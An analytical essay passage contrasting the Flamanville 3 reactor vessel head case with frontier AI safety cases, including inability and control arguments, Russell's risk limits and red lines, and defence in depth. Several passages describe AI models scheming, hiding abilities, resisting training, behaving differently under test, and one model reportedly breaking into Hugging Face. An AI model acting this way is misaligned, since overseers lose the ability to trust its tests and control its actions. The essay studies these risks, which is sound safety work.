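In June 2017, World Nuclear News' *EDF 'aims to prove' Flamanville 3 reactor cap can stay* reported that EDF hoped to keep the vessel head by showing that regular maintenance would make a replacement unnecessary. ASN kept the deadline for replacing it when it authorised the vessel in 2018. At the time, EDF expected to start the reactor in autumn 2019, but construction ran late, and in May 2023 ASN (2023) let EDF use the head until the first refuelling outage.

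Even with the extension, the head would be in service for only about two years, from the reactor's first sustained chain reaction on 3 September 2024 to its first outage in autumn 2026. Under the original schedule, it would have been in service for about five years.

In July 2024, EDF applied to replace the head. ASNR, the authority formed when ASN and IRSN merged in 2025, granted permission on 22 April 2026 in its *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2026-025339* (2026). The new head had reached the site by mid-June. On 23 September, Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026) reported that EDF would shut the reactor down that Saturday for a planned 350 days, until September 2027, and replace the head during the outage.

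### Did the system fail or work?

In *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid*, Laponche and Labrousse (2026), who write for the French association Global Chance, see the case as a scandal. They report that ASN warned EDF about quality problems at Creusot Forge as early as 2005. They also say that Areva identified the carbon anomaly in 2006, eight years before the date IRSN gives. If they are right about 2006, Areva knew about the problem and went ahead anyway.

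They also allege that the forge falsified quality documents. ASN's opinion confirms "irregularities" at the plant and reports that Areva NP repeated some tests and inspections of the heads, with satisfactory results. Laponche and Labrousse object that a government order of December 2015 let the companies get around the rules. The government issued that order eight months after the anomaly became public, and Areva NP did intend to seek authorisation under it.

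The opposite reading is that the checks worked. A compulsory test revealed the problem almost ten years before the reactor started. The companies then had to gather much more evidence about this steel than they otherwise would have, and that evidence showed that the design had enough margin to tolerate the mistake. Where EDF could not keep checking the steel, the regulator required a new part.

The critics have the better case about manufacture, and the regulator about the strength of the steel. IRSN's assessment supports both. It found the margins smaller than they should have been but still sufficient, and concluded that the first level of defence in depth was "affected". Areva NP's calculations could not by themselves restore the guarantees that good manufacture should have provided, so IRSN wanted extra inspections. Such a loss would matter less for a pump with two backups, but a reactor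 vessel has no other level of defence behind the first.

The discovery also came after the vessel had been installed, which made the regulator's choice harder because rejecting the vessel would have been far more expensive than rejecting an ingot at the forge. Laponche and Labrousse call the 2018 authorisation an economic compromise. ASN's published reasoning is technical and does not show that cost was decisive, but IRSN noted that its assessment had not examined whether the companies could repair the top head or replace the bottom one.

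A smaller dispute concerns the start of operation in 2024. According to Laponche and Labrousse, some people wanted EDF to wait for the new top head, which they expected within a few months. That expectation was reasonable at the time, since World Nuclear News' *ASN allows longer use of Flamanville EPR vessel head* had given October 2024 as the delivery date. The head arrived in June 2026, so waiting for it could have delayed the start by about two years.

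Anyone who calculated the chance of a rupture before the discovery would have assumed steel with no more than 0.22% carbon. Their answer could have been wrong even if their arithmetic was perfect, which is the kind of error Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warned about. The margin at Flamanville was large enough to cover this error, but the companies only learned that by cutting up three domes after the vessel was in place.

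## Comparison with safety cases for frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

Nobody seems to have applied practical elimination to AI by name, though AI safety researchers have borrowed other ideas from reactor safety, including defence in depth, numerical risk limits and the safety case. A comparison therefore has to start from each field's own requirements. The comparison here mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

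### How the safety case reached AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Two works from 2024 brought it to frontier AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) explained how a developer could argue that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, October 2024) divided such a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme that year, and the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

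Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the robber is an infant and could not steal it. A control argument is that the robber is in jail. A trustworthiness argument is that the robber could steal the diamond but would not. A deference argument relies on the word of the security company's boss, who stands for a credible AI adviser. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in that order as models become more powerful. They also rated sixteen specific arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very capable systems, and none got full marks on all three.

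### Russell's limit on the risk of extinction

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wants developers to prove that the risk is below a fixed limit. He derives the limit from nuclear power, but reports of his figures differ. In an interview in Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he took one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a meltdown. He said the acceptable chance of human extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, which makes current AI "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

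Koch, in *Germansplaining*, reports a talk in Munich in January 2026 in which the speaker put the meltdown figure at one in a million and the gap at a factor of ten million. That month, Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable risk of extinction would presumably be zero.

Regulators have accepted much higher meltdown rates than either of Russell's figures. INSAG's goal for future plants was severe core damage no more than once per 100,000 reactor-years, and core melts have happened about once per 4,000 reactor-years. One in ten million is closer to what designers claim for large releases. The difference between a meltdown and a large release matters because practical elimination concerns the release, which doesn't always follow a meltdown. Very little radioactive material escaped after the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

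The size of the gap also depends on whether the risk is measured per year. Some heads of AI companies put the chance of extinction at about 10%, which is not an annual figure. Spread evenly over a century, it is about 0.1% per year, or 100,000 times the annual limit of one in 100 million. Without this conversion, the ratio would be ten million.

Russell's conclusion still holds after these corrections. Even if society accepted the same annual risk of extinction that INSAG accepted for core damage in a future plant, one in 100,000, a risk of 0.1% per year would be 100 times too high.

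The estimate of AI risk is the weaker part of the comparison. Whitworth lists estimates of 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports similar figures, and some far higher, among leading researchers. These are personal judgements, not calculations from failure rates. If a number were enough, a developer could meet Russell's limit by guessing lower. Nuclear regulators refused to accept a number alone, even though they had data on pumps and valves.

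In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), a talk to AI safety researchers, Russell asked for more than a numerical risk limit. He called for proof of safety in advance, as for medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and blamed AI companies for choosing a technology about which "it's impossible to make high confidence statements". *Taking control* (2023) had already proposed nuclear-style risk limits for AI, but acknowledged that experts did not know how to show that an AI system was safe.

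There is also no agreement on who should set the limit. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace society's accepted risk thresholds to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. They find no agreed equivalent for AI and want the public to help decide. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, but only for one deployment over a limited period. Ten such deployments a year, each at the limit, would carry a combined chance of about 1% per year. The IAEA's rule on combined frequencies avoids this problem for reactors.

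### The argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks

In 2024, researchers at the AI Security Institute turned Clymer and colleagues' inability argument into a safety case template for cyberattack risk. The developer lists ways a model could help an attacker and designs safe test tasks to stand in for them. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can find weaknesses in a login system when given the relevant information. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that it cannot help with the attacks.

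The argument needs a red team, a group of experts who play the attacker, and it needs every link in the chain to hold:

| What the developer must show | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|
| The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous uses | Attackers, or the model itself, think of another method |
| A model that fails the test tasks could not carry out the attacks | The attack does not require those skills |
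| The model fails even after training on human demonstrations of the tasks | It could succeed by a method the demonstrations do not show |
| Such training brings out any hidden ability | There is too little training data, or the model resists the training |
| The model will stay unable while it is in use | It learns, someone retrains it, or users connect it to better software |

Clymer and colleagues guard against such errors mainly with a margin of safety. Developers also test the model on easier versions of each task. If it can manage only a simple exercise, it is probably far from being able to attack a real network. Engineers at Flamanville relied on a margin in the same way.

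Feakins and colleagues object that the template presents no argument connecting its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. For instance, a low test score means little until the developer explains why a real attack would require the skills tested.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues examined how much confidence a cyber inability argument can earn. They found it difficult to put a number on their confidence, although trying to do so helped improve the case. This alone would not disqualify the argument under the nuclear rules, which require high confidence but do not define it numerically. The harder problem is that the whole argument depends on knowing when training brings out a model's hidden abilities, which engineers do not yet understand well.

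An inability argument can also become outdated quickly. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that current systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes in any plausible setting. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was restricting access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, describes another case from 2026, in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

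The new models did not make the older ones more dangerous, so an argument about a 2024 model might still be true. But in only about two years, developers lost a general reason for considering their best models safe. By contrast, a reactor that holds its fuel in separate pressure tubes will be no more able to spray out molten fuel at high pressure in 2060 than it is today. When IRSN agrees that an accident is practically eliminated, it also treats that agreement as provisional, but it does so because knowledge and technology improve.

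Clymer and colleagues had already rated inability arguments as strong evidence for weak models but poorly suited to more capable ones. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, it moved from an inability argument to a control argument, much as a reactor designer who cannot prove an accident physically impossible has to rely on equipment to prevent it.

### Unacceptable outcomes, impossibility and independent layers

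Practical elimination and AI safety cases both begin with a list of accidents. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to replace the vague claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" with claims about specific outcomes, such as that it will not help build weapons of mass destruction. Reactor designers can also look for accidents by working up from the components of a known plant, but AI developers have no comparable inventory of a model's possible behaviour. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will always miss something.

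Feakins and colleagues add that developers have not agreed on what belongs on the list. For example, they have not agreed on whether a model pursuing a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage.

Russell proposes red lines that no AI system may cross, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems would not cross them. He prefers to prohibit specific behaviour because he finds "safe" too general to define for a technology with so many uses, whereas an aircraft mainly has to avoid touching the ground unless the pilot wants it to. His proposal is the closest existing one to practical elimination for AI, since it also names unacceptable events and puts the burden of proof on the designer. According to Gardels,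 the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face crossed one of Russell's red lines.

Proof in the nuclear sense would require some counterpart to physical impossibility. An inability argument resembles one, but it depends on tests and on the model staying unchanged. Russell's "formal oracles" are a better candidate. The AI in such a system would only choose which mathematically valid step of reasoning to take next, so it could produce only true consequences of the information it received. Russell also wants computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof of safety they can check. Both proposals would limit what a system can do through how it is built. But Feakins and colleagues expect mathematical proof methods to struggle with networks as complex as today's general-purpose models, so neither proposal would do much for those models.

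Developers can also add layers of protection. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) borrows defence in depth from reactor safety, among other fields, and cites a near miss in January 1961, when only the last safety mechanism prevented a nuclear detonation on American soil. Layers within a single model are hard to keep independent. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer cannot remove all dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback and then adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Both methods change the same network, so a trick that gets past one could well get past the other. A separate program that checks the model's output is more independent, though less so if it is a copy of that model.

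The argument must also stay valid while the system is in use. Clymer and colleagues want outside auditors to monitor continuously whether it does, and to revoke the system's certification if new evidence undermines it. The developer can then withdraw the system only if it has kept the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) secure, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. By contrast, a regulator that loses confidence in a reactor can order the operator to shut it down.

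### Designing for safety or arguing for release

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise AI safety cases for coming too late. In their view, developers train a model, test it, and then write a case for releasing it because they found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash during tests. They say an AI safety case should likewise cover choices about training data, model design and the organisation that builds the model. Clymer and colleagues do concentrate on deployment, although they include use inside the company and say their method could also inform decisions about continuing training.

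Nuclear regulators would agree with Feakins and colleagues, given that the IAEA advises starting early and the problem at Flamanville was discovered late. An AI developer can usually retrain a model more easily than EDF could replace a reactor vessel. But by the time a model is finished, the developer has spent a great deal on it and competitors may be close behind, so it faces a similar temptation to find a favourable argument.

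Russell would change the design. He compares making a finished AI system safe to making an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. His research group works on systems that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them, even when someone wants to switch them off. In 2024 such systems could help players build things in the video game Minecraft, but he admitted they were not ready to replace ChatGPT.

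According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Someone who has to write a case for a conclusion may look for support and explain away evidence against it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks from the start of development, and that Greenblatt is describing what safety engineers call paper safety, a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

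This reply defends the ideal better than the practice. Starting earlier gives a developer more evidence, but it does not make the developer impartial. Clymer and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, in which outside experts write a "risk case" against the system and evaluators weigh it against the safety case, as in a trial. They borrow the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Feakins and colleagues point out that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. They are right about the history, but this does not answer Greenblatt. Somebody independent still has to look for reasons why the developer is wrong, as IRSN did to some extent at Flamanville.

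### Where the analogy breaks down

Reactor designers know the laws that govern a melting core, though they do not understand everything about it. AI developers have no comparable theory of their models. According to Koch, Russell says that companies grow these systems instead of designing them and do not know how they work. A developer may therefore learn little from a good test result about how the model will behave in a different situation. Clymer and colleagues worry especially about rare inputs that make a model misbehave badly. Such inputs may never turn up in testing but could occur in real use, because the model is used far more often than it is tested.

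The AI system that a safety case covers also keeps changing. The operator of a power plant controls most of the changes to the plant over the years, but users of an AI model can connect it to new software that makes it much more capable, and they can retrain it if its weights are public. The red team would have to foresee these changes.

The most serious difference is that a model may act strategically against its tests, whereas a valve does not behave differently because an inspector is watching. Clymer and colleagues consider the possibility that an advanced model could hide its abilities, resist training meant to reveal them, or behave well while waiting for an opportunity to do harm. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, which used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming, or covert pursuit of a model's own goals, from over 10% to under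 1%. That is a large improvement if the model behaves the same way outside the tests, but a model that had only learned to recognise the tests could produce the same figures.

Nuclear safety has less to offer on deliberate harm, since WENRA's report on practical elimination leaves out sabotage. Control arguments come closer to what is needed, and their approach is more familiar in security engineering than in reactor design. They assume that some models and users are already trying to cause a catastrophe by the best means available, and the developer has to show that these attempts would fail.

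*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by researchers at the University of York, argues, to the contrary, that established safety methods can cover both narrow and general-purpose AI. It calls for a safety case that covers the whole system in its setting, with traceable reasoning and effort in proportion to the risk. Feakins and colleagues, also at York, think much of the method carries over too, including records of every known hazard and explicit decisions about who accepts the remaining risk. They think many quantitative techniques may not. They have a point, because none of this requires a complete theory of the system. Nuclear engineers also vary their assumptions when they cannot quantify the uncertainty in a severe accident.

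It is less clear that the usual rule for when to stop adding protection carries over to AI. British regulators and WENRA both let an operator stop once the cost of more protection would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues recognise that the harm from extinction appears infinite, and suggest that this rule eases the difficulty. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost of reducing its probability can be disproportionate, so the rule would never allow a developer to stop and release the model unless someone first put a finite value on human survival.
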